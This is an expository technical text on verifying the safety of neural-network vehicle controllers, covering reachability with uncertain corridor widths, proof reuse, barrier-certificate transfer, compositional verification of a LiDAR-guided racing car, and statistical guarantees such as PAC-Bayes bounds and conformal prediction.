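An illustrative calculation shows how quickly D can use up a margin when nothing corrects an error. Suppose the altered readings shift the steering by 1 degree, a thirtieth of the network's range. At 2.4 m/s and with a 0.45 m wheelbase, the heading changes by 2.4 × tan 1° / 0.45 = 0.093 radians per second. After 2 seconds the car has drifted sideways by about ½ × 2.4 × 0.093 × 2² = 0.45 m. In a corridor 1.5 m wide, that is all the room between the centre line and the 0.3 m zone. With the steering rule above, the same 1-degree error pushes the car 5.6 cm off the line and no further. (The corridor width is an assumption.)

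### Verifying every width at once

A sound alternative that doesn't require comparing paths is to add the corridor's width w to the car's state, with dw/dt = 0 and a starting range such as 1.48 to 1.52 m. The width is then unknown but constant, and a reachability tool handles it like an unknown starting position. The LiDAR equations use w to compute the readings. The unsafe set also depends on w, so each position counts as safe or unsafe according to the walls of its own corridor.

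The tool should preserve the link between positions and widths. Taylor models can do this because they express every variable as a polynomial in the starting values, which now include the width w. A method that stored positions and widths as separate ranges would check cars from the wide corridor against the walls of the narrow one. Treating the width as a disturbance that may change at any moment is also sound, but it adds corridors whose walls move while the car is driving, which makes the reachable set larger than necessary.

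Checking only the narrowest and widest corridors would not be enough, because danger may not increase steadily with a parameter. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* tests a small network that balances a pole on a moving cart, varying gravity and the pole's mass and length. On average, the network handled different masses and did worse as gravity increased, but for length it did worse only within a particular range. In many settings the motion stayed safe despite looking very unlike anything from training, so unfamiliarity is not a reliable measure of danger.

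The extra variable adds computing time mainly because it has to be cut into slices. One of the easier racing-car networks needed 40 slices of the starting range, at 0.5 cm each, and about 53 hours of computing. If the width needs equally thin slices, the 4 cm range above multiplies that time by eight, to about 420 hours, or a little over five hours when spread across the team's 80-core machine. In the preprint, one of the smaller DDPG networks needed 0.2 cm slices, which took about 4,126 seconds each. With the width also cut into 0.2 cm slices, it would take about 2,300 hours, or 29 hours on that machine. These are rough estimates, and an uncertain width may also multiply the paths the tool has to follow.

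Each further parameter multiplies the computation again. Varying the widths of both hallways and the angle of the turn, with eight slices each, would take 512 times the original computation. That is still only about two weeks on 80 cores for the easier network, but slicing ten parameters the same way would be infeasible. Slicing gives a definite answer for every width in the range, includes the effect of the jumps, and needs no Lipschitz constant. If some slices fail, the result still shows which widths have a proof.

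### Reusing the proof of a network

Redoing a safety proof after every change seems wasteful, particularly when engineers keep widening the conditions in which a vehicle may drive. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) ask when a proof about a network still holds after the network's input domain grows. They want to preserve the property that every input in the domain produces an output in a permitted set.

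Many such proofs work layer by layer. For each layer, the verifier computes a state abstraction, a set containing all the values the layer's neurons can take. The proof succeeds if the last set lies inside the permitted outputs. If inputs from the larger domain still produce only values in the old set at some layer, the rest of the old proof applies unchanged. Only the layers up to that point need a new check, and a precise method may be fast enough for them even if it is too slow for the whole network.

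In the paper's example, two inputs range from −1 to 1, and the old proof bounds one neuron in the second layer by 12. If the range of both inputs is extended to 1.1, the neuron's exact maximum is 6.2, so the old bound still holds and the later layers don't need to be rechecked. A cruder calculation gives 12.4, which is above the old bound, because it assumes that two neurons in the first layer reach their maximum together, and no input makes both of them large.

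A Lipschitz constant provides another test. If every new input lies within κ of an old one and the network's Lipschitz constant is ℓ, every new output lies within ℓκ of an old one. For example, if ℓ = 100 and κ = 0.02, outputs that ranged from 1 to 8 could now range from −1 to 10, which is acceptable if the permitted range is −10 to 10. This is the margin argument again, but it covers a single pass through the network instead of 7 seconds of driving, so the differences don't compound.

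Cheng and Yan also reuse network abstractions, which are simpler networks whose outputs include all those of the original. If engineers retrain the network slightly and the same abstraction still covers it, the old proof carries over. This handles only a change of weights on the same inputs, so a larger input domain also requires one of the other tests.

Cheng and Yan tried the approach on a one-tenth-scale vehicle that follows a lane by camera. The vehicle's network takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs one number that sets the horizontal position of the next waypoint in the image. Because verification tools could not handle the whole network, they verified only the layers after the convolutional ones. They set the input range for those layers from the lowest and highest values recorded there, plus a buffer, and enlarged it when driving produced values outside it. In four cases,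 rechecking with the larger range took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original time. For retrained networks, rechecking took between 4% and 38%, counting only the longest of several checks that can run in parallel.

None of this covers the closed loop, because the verified property concerns the network's output for each input and doesn't include the vehicle's motion. The property may permit a sharp right turn, which is safe in the bend but not halfway along a straight wall. The possible time saving is also smaller in a case like the racing car's, where the network accounted for at most a fifth of the verification time.

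The idea could extend to the loop, though Cheng and Yan do not do this. Suppose the old proof stored the possible states and steering commands for each of the car's 70 control steps. After the wall moves, the verifier computes new readings for the stored states and checks whether the network's commands stay within the stored range. If they do at every step, the old reachable sets still contain every path of the car. Only the unsafe region has then changed, so D drops out and a margin greater than Δ is enough. However, tight proofs link each command to the state that caused it. A proof that stores commands as plain ranges loses this link and may become too loose to succeed on any track.

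### Carrying a certificate to another system

A barrier certificate is a different kind of proof that makes comparisons over a single step natural. It is a function B of the state that is at most zero on all starting states, positive on all unsafe states, and never increases as the system moves. B therefore stays at or below zero as the car drives, so the car never reaches an unsafe state. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, note that barrier certificates don't require dividing the state space into cells, but that failing to find one gives no information about whether the system is safe.

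*Transfer Learning for Barrier Certificates* (Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2023) adapts a certificate from a source system to a changed target system while keeping the same controller. One neural network generates a candidate certificate, and another is trained to distinguish its values from those of the old one. The main test is a pendulum with mass 1 and length 1, for which finding a certificate from scratch takes about 50 minutes.

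| Mass of target | Length of target | Training iterations | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.05 | 600 | 7 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 2,458 | 19 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 3,689 | 25 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 7,000 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | no result | no result |

Extending the proof takes more effort as the walls differ more, until training no longer converges and the method fails. This failure does not prove that the old controller no longer works, although Nadali and colleagues interpret it that way. The formal guarantee also needs a true upper bound on the certificate's Lipschitz constant, but they estimate the constant from sampled slopes and ignore the error in that estimate.

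The reverse approach keeps the certificate and replaces the controller. In *Transfer of Safety Controllers Through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model*, Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani (2024) compute where the source system would go next and train a network to find a command that takes the target system to the same place. They measure the largest remaining mismatch E over a grid of states and add a term G for the states between grid points, which they derive from the Lipschitz constants of both systems and both controllers. The certificate carries over if

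L_B (G + E) ≤ η,

where L_B is the certificate's own Lipschitz constant and η is the slack with which the source system satisfies its conditions.

Taken literally, their definition requires B to fall by at least η in every step, from every state of a closed and bounded set that the system never leaves. A continuous function cannot keep falling by a fixed positive amount on such a set, so η has to be zero, which leaves no margin for mismatch. The 2023 paper has the same problem, so its results are better evidence of how hard adaptation becomes than of certified safety. A small repair is to require that every step from a state with B ≤ 0 ends at B ≤ −η. A mismatch that satisfies the inequality then cannot raise B above zero, and the argument works.

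With this repair, the method could also handle a moved wall. Nadali and colleagues assume that source and target have the same unsafe states, but moving a wall changes them. Because B exceeds η on the old unsafe states, it remains positive on the new ones if L_B Δ ≤ η. The altered LiDAR readings matter only through their effect within one control step. In a tenth of a second, a 1-degree steering difference turns the car by half a degree and moves it sideways by about a millimetre. Even a jump in the readings at the corner has a limited effect, because the steering range is limited. These effects do not accumulate over 7 seconds if the certificate has enough slack, which requires a controller that actively brings the car back from the edge of the safe region.

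*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) handles a new unsafe set by drawing a box around it and looking for a certificate valid within that box. The method starts from a certificate for another, already certified box, stretches and shifts it to fit, and adjusts its weights by solving a system of linear inequalities. It runs its checks on a grid, with extra slack derived from the grid spacing and Lipschitz constants to cover the states in between. The slack matters because training a neural certificate on sampled states does not by itself make it valid. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) notes that several earlier studies reused learned certificates without verifying them, so their evidence for transfer is only experimental.

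Systems that differ more deeply, for example in the number of state variables, need an explicit measure of how far apart they are. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli et al., 2026) transfers a certificate from a simple model to a quadrotor by shrinking the safe region according to the current error between the two. The proof must assume that this error limits the difference in position, that a known translation of commands makes the error decay at a known rate, and that any remaining mismatch shrinks with the error. The safety reserve must then grow fast enough with the error to outweigh that mismatch. The theorem claims that the resulting inequality holds for every command, but a certificate of this type guarantees only that some safe command exists in each state, so the quadrotor must still find one within the limits of its motors.

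*Data-based Transfer Stabilization in Linear Systems* (2022) starts from an assumed distance between the source and target systems. It uses that distance to construct a set of systems that must contain the target, then seeks one controller that stabilises all of them, much like verifying every hallway width at once. The difference between two hallways can be measured with a tape measure, but the distance between two vehicles, or between a vehicle and its model, is much harder to obtain. Samari and colleagues describe the mismatch between an identified model and the true system as still difficult to quantify, and Nadali and colleagues leave a clear notion of closeness to future work.

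## Any track assembled from five verified segments

A proof that follows the racing car for 7 seconds covers one turn. Following it for a whole lap is much harder because approximation errors build up, and the result would still hold for only one track. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) avoids both problems by proving safety one segment at a time. It keeps the bicycle equations, constant throttle and 21 LiDAR rays of the one-turn proof. The result covers every track built from five kinds of segment: a straight, a 90-degree left or right turn, and a sharper 120-degree left or right turn.

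The approach comes from Hoare logic, which proves a program correct piece by piece. Each piece of code has a condition that must hold before it runs and another that holds afterwards. The proofs of two consecutive pieces can be combined if the condition that holds after the first implies the condition required before the second.

### Two conditions and an induction

Every segment q has a pre-region pre(q) at its entrance and a post-region post(q) at its exit. Positions are relative to the segment's own start, so crossing a joint changes the car's coordinates without moving the car. The proof needs two conditions:

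- From every state in pre(q), the car reaches post(q) in finite time, without touching a wall and without leaving the segment anywhere outside post(q).
- For every segment q′ that may follow q, every state in post(q), rewritten in the coordinates of q′, lies in pre(q′).

Suppose the car starts in the pre-region of the first segment. Induction shows that it enters every segment k in that segment's pre-region, having touched no wall. For k = 1, this is the starting assumption. If it holds for some k, the car safely reaches the post-region of segment k by the first condition, and is then in the pre-region of segment k + 1 by the second. The argument works for any order of segments. The car also completes every segment, because the first condition rules out a controller that stops halfway down a corridor.

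Five kinds of segment can form almost 9.8 million different sequences of ten, but the verifier only has to check the five segments and the 25 possible joints between them. Checking the joints takes little computation because it involves only boxes and linear inequalities.

Approximation errors do not carry over from one segment to the next, since each proof starts from the whole pre-region. But the controller must bring cars that enter anywhere in one segment's pre-region close enough together that they all exit inside the next segment's pre-region. This is a weaker requirement than the contraction described for moved walls, because paths may spread apart in the middle of a turn if they come back together by the exit. Differences in forward position, which steering cannot correct, also matter less, because a segment ends at a place in the corridor instead of at a fixed time.

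The segment proofs must also hold regardless of what lies beyond the exit, although a LiDAR with a 5 m range can detect walls past a joint. The coordinates that Ivanov and colleagues give for the 90-degree right turn put its inner corner 5 m beyond the entrance. The car's LiDAR therefore measures the same distances as in a straight corridor until the car crosses the joint.

### Finding a box that fits every joint

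Because any segment may follow any other, all five share the same pre-region. To find it, Ivanov and colleagues use an algorithm that begins with small boxes at the entrances and exits and simulates cars starting from random states inside them. If a car leaves a segment outside the post-region box, the algorithm enlarges the box to include that state. The next segment's pre-region must also include it, which adds new starting states to simulate. The boxes stop growing if the controller makes the cars' states converge strongly enough. The search fails if a box would have to include a state from which a simulated car has crashed.

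The boxes are only candidates until Verisig has checked them. Ivanov and colleagues repeated the cycle of training, searching and verifying three or four times, with different rewards, before a controller passed. The search produced this pre-region for the LiDAR-guided car:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance from the left wall | 0.75 to 0.83 m |
| Distance past the entrance | 0 to 0.24 m |
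| Heading relative to the corridor | −0.0042 to +0.002 rad |
| Speed | exactly 2.4 m/s |

The car therefore has to leave every turn within a band 8 cm wide, with its heading within a range of about 0.36 degrees. The verified box is slightly larger to allow for the verifier's approximation errors. Judging by the number of slices, the box is probably about 10 cm by 25 cm.

The theorem requires the car to travel at exactly 2.4 m/s, the modelled car's top speed. A car that starts from a standstill approaches this speed but never reaches it, so the theorem strictly excludes such a car. This hardly matters in the model, because after 7 seconds the car is less than 0.1 mm/s below top speed. But no real car holds its speed that precisely, and allowing for a range of speeds would add another uncertain quantity to every proof.

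### Guessing the segment from the LiDAR

The car has one steering network for 90-degree turns and one for 120-degree turns. Left turns use the same networks with the readings and commands mirrored, and the 90-degree network also steers on straights. The car has no map, so a segment predictor made of six small networks selects the steering network. Five are exit detectors, one for each kind of segment, and the sixth classifies the segment the car is in. At each step, the exit detector for the currently predicted segment processes the LiDAR scan. If it detects no exit, the prediction stays the same. Otherwise, the sixth network makes a new prediction from the same scan.

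No predictor could always be right, because a 120-degree turn looks like a straight segment while its corner is out of sensor range. Ivanov and colleagues therefore state the first condition for the complete controller, including the predictor. If the scans in a reachable set could lead to different guesses, Verisig follows each guess and the steering it produces. The proof succeeds only if the car reaches the post-region in every case, so the predictor can guess wrong as long as the car recovers. In simulated drives, the predictor sometimes guessed the wrong segment when the car was far from a turn, but it switched to the right one in time.

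*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) defines this kind of requirement more generally. A policy is uniformly safe if it is safe in every environment that is plausible at the start. The definition covers all of them because someone must certify the policy before knowing the true environment. The policy may still act differently once its observations differ, as the car does when a corner comes into view.

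The theorem used in the racing-car proof is about controllers whose command depends only on the current scan, but the car's predictor also stores its previous guess. The induction still works if each segment's proof covers every guess that might be stored when the car enters that segment. Ivanov and colleagues mention that the stored guess adds modes to the hybrid system, but they do not specify which guesses each proof covered.

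### Straights of any length

A proof with a fixed time limit cannot cover straights of every length. But the sensor readings in a straight corridor do not depend on the car's distance along it, so only the car's sideways position, heading and speed matter. One way to cover every length is to find a set of these values that the car never leaves. Such a set is hard to find because a car at its right-hand edge, pointing slightly to the right, leaves it at once, even if the network soon steers the car back.

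Ivanov and colleagues instead use a recurrent set R, to which the car keeps returning. R lies within the post-region's range of sideways positions, headings and speeds. They prove that a car from the pre-region safely reaches R before the end of the shortest permitted straight. They also prove that a car starting in R returns to R within some number of steps, after moving forward at least a fixed distance and staying within the post-region's range throughout. By repeating this return, the car travels down a corridor of any permitted length and is in the post-region wherever the corridor ends.

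*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) looks for a set of states in which a car in a lane can always remain, given the right steering commands. Those commands can be chosen to keep the car in the set, whereas a recurrent set must be found for a network that is already trained. The paper's lane-keeping example covers only a lane width of 3.5 m and a speed of 6 m/s.

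### Nineteen days of computing

Verisig split each turn's pre-region into 1,000 slices. The times below are averages per slice, and the totals follow by multiplication.

| Segment | Slices | Paths per slice | Hours per slice | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees right | 1,000 | 8.22 | 5.80 | 5,800 |
| 90 degrees left | 1,000 | 6.77 | 7.08 | 7,080 |
| 120 degrees right | 1,000 | 12.17 | 12.22 | 12,220 |
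| 120 degrees left | 1,000 | 14.62 | 11.41 | 11,410 |
| Straight, reaching R | 20 | 1.35 | 0.93 | 19 |
| Straight, returning to R | 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The proofs take about 36,500 core-hours in total, or 19 days on an 80-core machine with every core busy. Most of that time is spent on cases where the controller detects a joint between segments up to a tenth of a second late. Without those cases, the four turns take about 208 hours. The sharper turns take longer because they open onto a wider space, where more rays could hit one wall or another, and because hard steering magnifies approximation errors. Some slices split into more than 70 paths and took over 60 hours. Left and right turns need separate proofs because the predictor, unlike the steering, is not symmetric.

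Sensing accounts for nearly all of the verification time. Ivanov and colleagues also verified a version of the car whose controller knows its true position, heading and segment. That version has smaller networks and a pre-region 30 cm wide, and its proofs take a little over four hours in total. In the LiDAR version, the networks account for only about 5% of the verification time.

Newer tools might reduce these hours. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses branch-and-bound on closed loops with neural networks, splitting each proof into smaller problems that graphics processors can solve in parallel. However, *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the limit for reachability proofs based on network verification at controllers with hundreds of neurons, about the size of the racing car's eight networks combined.

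Dividing the track also made training easier. Ivanov and colleagues tried to train a single network to drive a full lap of one track from LiDAR readings, using 64, 128 or 256 neurons per layer. They ran each set-up five times, and no network completed a lap safely. Single networks given the true state also failed. The divided controller learned quickly and reliably, but it had the advantage of a predictor trained beforehand. The experiment shows that single networks are harder to train, though Ivanov and colleagues accept that a larger network or a different reward might have worked.

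### A 100-degree turn is not covered

The theorem covers changes in the order and number of segments, but not small changes in the shape of a turn. A 100-degree turn lies between two verified angles, but the proofs for those angles don't show that it is safe. The car might leave the turn 2 cm outside the box, and the proof would then not apply to the rest of the track. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover a corridor 1.6 m wide or a speed of 2.5 m/s.

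The proof does not cover a sensor that is noisy or loses rays, as the real one did in the one-turn study, because the observation model assumes that every ray returns the exact distance, up to 5 m. The compositional study includes no drives with a real car.

The spacing of the corners is also fixed. By the coordinates above, two successive 90-degree right turns have their inner corners 11.5 m apart, so a building with corners 6 m apart needs a new segment and a new proof. The safety property treats the car as a square reaching 15 cm from its centre in each direction, but the car is 45 cm long in the equations, so its nose could touch a wall in a turn while the square stays clear.

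If the existing networks could already drive a 100-degree turn from the shared pre-region to a matching exit, adding that turn to the library would require a proof only for the new segment. But if engineers retrain the predictor to recognise the new turn, they change the complete controller and have to redo all the old segment proofs.

To cover a range of widths, the proof would have to treat the width as an unknown constant in every segment, as described for a single turn. If the range had to be split into eight slices, the total computation would grow to about 292,000 hours, which would take five months on the same machine. Whatever the width of a corridor, the cars would also have to leave it through a box that fits the next corridor.

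### Later work on varying tracks and environments

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) keeps the induction but allows for perception errors. Its racing car moves on a coarse grid, with 15 positions across, 17 along and eight headings. A network estimates the car's state from 21 LiDAR rays, and the paper uses simulated scans to measure how often the network confuses one state with another. It then uses these frequencies to model each segment as a Markov chain, which gives the probability of every next state.

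The pre-region becomes a condition φ on the probabilities of the car's possible states. Suppose that a car entering any segment under φ fails with probability at most ε, and that if it does not fail, φ holds again at the exit. Then the probability of failing somewhere in k segments, in any order, is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

Failing means hitting a wall or taking too long. With left turns, right turns and straights, the smallest ε that worked was 0.74. This gives an upper bound on the chance of failure above 99% for only four segments, which is practically useless. Without left turns, ε falls to 0.13 and the bound for four segments to 43%. The rule is loose, since a direct calculation for four right turns from a good starting position gives a worst case of 6.9%. Watson and colleagues warn against relying on the absolute numbers because the models are so coarse.

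Watson and colleagues' computation took about six minutes for the racing car, and it allows for mistakes by the perception network. But it assumes that the car always knows which kind of segment it is in, an assumption the 2021 proof did not need, and it treats the measured error frequencies as exact. They leave continuous changes in the environment to future work.

Some recent methods handle continuous changes, usually with a weaker guarantee. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the environment's parameters part of the state and trains one policy to be safe for every value where safety is possible, but training alone does not prove that the policy succeeds. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) trains a network to predict the states from which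 a robot can still reach safety, given a layout of obstacles. It then certifies the predicted set while the robot operates, and the guarantee holds with a chosen probability.

*HJRNO* (2025) makes similar predictions for randomly shaped obstacles, and its results show why separate safety proofs do not automatically combine. The set of dangerous states around two obstacles can be larger than the two separate sets combined, because a car that could avoid either obstacle alone may be unable to avoid both. Corners placed close together could cause the same problem on a track, which is why the long approach to each turn matters.

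When the vehicle's physics change in only part of the environment, parts of a compositional proof may still hold. *VeRecycle* (2025) considers a robot that crosses a nine-room warehouse. Each move between rooms has its own policy and a certificate that guarantees a minimum probability of success. Given the region where the physics have changed, the method calculates what the old certificates still guarantee.

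A proof can also cover a continuous range of values by leaving quantities as symbols. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) does this for the speed limit, car length and braking strength in its description of safe highway driving. Its controller receives the positions and speeds of nearby cars directly, so the proof does not need to model how a laser scan changes as the walls move.

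## Tracks drawn at random from a known distribution

The proofs for the LiDAR-guided car cover every track in a set, but the longest took about 36,500 core-hours. A team that can tolerate a small share of unsafe tracks can use less computation by drawing tracks at random from a known distribution, driving each one in simulation and counting the crashes. This supports a claim such as "with 95% confidence, at most 1% of tracks from this distribution lead to a crash". The number of laser rays and the size of the network have little effect on the computation needed, because the team doesn't have to compute a reachable set.

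### Three hundred tracks without a crash

Let q be the probability that the car crashes on a track drawn from the distribution. If the draws are independent, the chance of driving N tracks without a crash is (1 − q)^N. This chance is below 5% whenever

q > 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

So a team that tests N tracks and, if it sees no crash, claims that q is at most the right-hand side will make a false claim at most 5% of the time, whatever q is. For N = 300 the limit is 0.99%. The limit is close to 3/N, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tracks, and one in a million takes about three million.

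The team can also allow for one or two crashes by driving more tracks. To support the 1% claim with 95% confidence, it needs 473 tracks if the vehicle crashes on one of them and 628 if it crashes on two. The team must fix the number of tracks in advance, because if it keeps driving until the results support the claim, it will make false claims more than 5% of the time.

N is the number of tracks, not the number of runs. Ivanov and colleagues drove their racing car 240 times, but always in the same hallway, so N is 1 for a claim about hallways in general.

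The team must also choose its controller before it draws the test tracks. Suppose it tests 50 controllers on the same 300 tracks and keeps one that never crashed. Any of the 50 might have been lucky, so the team has to divide 0.05 by 50 and use 0.001 instead. This raises the limit from 1.0% to 2.3%. Training a neural network amounts to choosing among vastly more than 50 controllers, so this simple correction does not work for it.

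### Learning from the tracks that support the guarantee

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, use a bound that stays valid when the same tracks serve for training and for the guarantee. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Their robot draws its controller at random from a probability distribution P, which training adjusts. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sampled environments,

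C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √[ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N ].

- C_D(P) is the expected cost in a new environment from the distribution D. If a crash costs 1 and a safe run costs 0, it is the probability of a crash.
- C_S(P) is the average cost in the N training environments.
- P₀ is the prior, a distribution over controllers that the team fixes before it sees any environment. The bound holds for any prior, but a poor one makes it loose.
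- KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(P/P₀) under P, which measures how far training has moved from the prior. It is zero if P = P₀. If P₀ gives 50 controllers equal weight and P picks one of them, it is ln 50, or about 3.9.
- δ is the accepted chance that the sampled environments are misleading.

With N = 100 environments and δ = 0.01, the square root is 0.195 even if training keeps the prior distribution unchanged, and 0.24 if it settles on one of 50 controllers. With 10,000 environments, these values fall to 0.022 and 0.026. Training minimises the whole right-hand side of the bound, so it moves away from the prior only if that prevents enough crashes to offset the larger square root.

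For the final guarantee, Majumdar and colleagues use a tighter version of the bound without the square root. It limits C_D to the largest value for which KL(C_S‖C_D), the divergence between two biased coins with probabilities C_S and C_D, is at most (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ))/N. If there are no crashes in 100 environments and P = P₀, it limits the crash probability to 7.3% instead of 19.5%.

In Majumdar and colleagues' main simulation, a wheeled robot drives at 2.5 m/s for 5 seconds among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. The robot measures distances along 20 rays, and each of its 50 possible controllers steers by a weighted sum of the inverse distances. They estimated the true success rates from 100,000 further environments.

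| Training environments | Guaranteed success (99% confidence) | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

Training on more environments hardly improved the driving. It mostly raised the guaranteed success rate towards the rate the robot already achieved. These controllers crash in about 8% of environments, so no amount of further data would guarantee a crash rate much below that.

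The hardware experiment used a 75 g drone flying at 2 m/s around cylinders in a netted area of 7 by 18 m. The drone has no obstacle sensor, so a motion-tracking system located it and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a 40-ray sensor would have measured. Training in 1,000 simulated environments gave a guarantee of 88.6% success with 99% confidence, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. Twenty trials are a weak test, since 18 successes are compatible with any true rate between about 68% and 99%. The theorem covers only the simulated drone, and using motion tracking on the real one avoided the kind of sensing faults that made the racing car crash.

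### Conformal prediction with ten numbers

Counting crashes discards information, because a run that passes 1 cm from the wall counts the same as one that passes 50 cm from it. Conformal prediction instead assigns each run a numerical score, such as the car's largest deviation from its predicted path in centimetres, and finds a limit that a new run's score will probably not exceed.

1. Drive ten calibration tracks and record the scores, for example 7, 4, 12, 6, 9, 3, 15, 8, 5 and 11.
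2. Sort them: 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 15.
3. Choose a coverage, the probability with which the limit should hold, such as 80%. Multiply it by the number of scores plus one, and round up. Here 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9.
4. Take the ninth smallest score, 12 cm, as the limit for the next track.

This is because a new track from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 11 scores, sorted from smallest to largest. Its score exceeds 12 cm only if it ranks tenth or eleventh, so it stays within the limit with probability at least 9/11, or 82%. Coverage of 90% requires using the tenth score, 15 cm, as the limit. Coverage of 95% would require an eleventh score, so ten tracks give no finite limit and the team needs at least 19.

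These probabilities are averages over the possible draws of calibration tracks. With ten calibration tracks, the probability that a new track's score is no higher than the largest calibration score is 10/11, or 91%. But a team that wants 95% confidence in the limit from its own ten tracks can claim only that it holds on at least 74% of new tracks, since 0.05^(1/10) = 0.74. This is the crash-counting bound with N = 10, if a "crash" means a score above the largest calibration score.

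The symmetry requires the calibration and test scores to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Ten tracks from one building followed by an eleventh from another are not exchangeable, nor are runs during which the tyres wear down. Successive moments of a single run aren't exchangeable either, because each state depends on the one before. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving each whole run one score, which is the largest scaled error in predicting how other road users will move, taken over all times and all road users. The same steps can bound the position error of a camera.

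### Which tracks make up the unsafe 1%

None of these guarantees identifies the unsafe tracks. Suppose corridor widths vary uniformly between 1.40 and 1.60 m, and the car crashes whenever the corridor is narrower than 1.402 m. Only 1% of tracks are unsafe, but in a building whose corridors are all 1.401 m wide, the car crashes every time. An attempt to prove safety deductively for the whole range of widths would have failed for those below 1.402 m, revealing the unsafe tracks.

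*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a 2024 survey, advises readers to check whether the distribution arises naturally from the problem or whether an analyst constructed it, for instance by sampling uniformly. A uniform distribution of corridor widths is constructed, because architects don't choose widths that way. The 1% is then a share of the parameter range, and it may have little to do with how often a vehicle will crash.

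A probability of failure can also come from the vehicle's physics instead of a random choice of track. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, start from a model that gives the probability of each outcome of an action. In their small example, a robot on slippery ground moves in the intended direction 70% of the time and in each of the other three directions 10% of the time. They divide the states into cells, find every action the network might take in each cell, and assume the worst one. This gives an upper bound on the probability of failure from each cell, so the bound applies to a particular situation. But the bound depends on the 70% and 10% figures being correct, and no sample of tracks supports them.

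### Correcting for a change of distribution

Suppose a team has shown that at most 1% of tracks from a distribution with density p lead to a crash, and the car then drives on tracks from another distribution with density p′. Let F be the set of tracks on which it crashes. The increase in the crash probability is

Pr′(F) − Pr(F) = ∫_F (p′ − p) ≤ ∫_{p′ > p} (p′ − p) = ½ ∫ |p′ − p|.

The inequality holds because the integral is largest when F contains exactly the tracks that have become more likely. The last step holds because both densities integrate to 1, so the total increase in density equals the total decrease. The final expression is the total variation distance between the two distributions. If it is at most ε, the crash probability is at most 1% + ε.

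If the corridor widths were uniform between 1.40 and 1.60 m and are now uniform between 1.41 and 1.61 m, the distance is 0.05, and the limit on the crash probability rises from 1% to 6%. This is a realistic worst case, because the old sample contained no corridors wider than 1.60 m and the car might crash in every corridor wider than that. If the new widths are instead uniform between 1.40 and 1.50 m, the distance is 0.5 and the limit becomes 51%. This limit is far too pessimistic, because no width has become more than twice as likely, so the crash probability can at most double, to 2%.

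Conformal prediction needs the same correction. According to *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025), which takes the rule from earlier work, a team that wants coverage 1 − γ under a shift of at most δ should calibrate for 1 − γ + δ. In the ten-number example, 80% coverage under a shift of up to 0.1 requires the 90% limit, so 12 cm becomes 15 cm. The vehicle itself can also cause a shift. When its planner starts using an error limit, the vehicle drives differently and reaches different states, where the errors may be larger than during calibration. The same paper proposes a separate limit for each region of states, on the assumption that the error distribution changes only gradually from one state to the next.

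Total variation also does not account for how similar two tracks are. If a builder rounds every width to the nearest millimetre, the total variation distance from the original continuous distribution is 1, the largest possible value, although the rounding would hardly affect the car. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move on average to turn one distribution into the other, so the same rounding gives a distance of less than a millimetre. Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, use this distance to bound the loss of coverage. On six datasets, their method reduced the coverage shortfall to 3.2%, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. Applying this to tracks would require scores that vary smoothly with the track, which is doubtful because LiDAR readings jump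 at an inside corner.

### How anyone could know the size of the shift

Majumdar and colleagues tested a version of their bound for cases where the test environments differ from the training environments. They trained on mostly small obstacles and tested on obstacles whose radii were uniform between 0.1 and 1.1 m, which made the average radius 11 cm larger. They knew that the divergence between the two distributions was at most 0.0819 because they had designed both. With 5,000 training environments, the bound guaranteed 80.3% success, and the measured rate was 91.8%. When they instead trained on 5,000 environments from the test distribution, the ordinary bound guaranteed 89.0%, almost nine percentage points more than the bound that corrected for the shift.

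Outside a simulator, the team will not be given such a figure. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) assumes a limit ε on the shift, acknowledges that it is often not known exactly beforehand, and treats it as a setting that makes the result more or less cautious. Varying ε can show how large a shift a guarantee could withstand, but not whether the real shift is smaller. The paper's definition also requires the old distribution to give some probability to everything that can happen under the new one. It therefore excludes a new building with 120-degree turns if the old sample could never have contained one.

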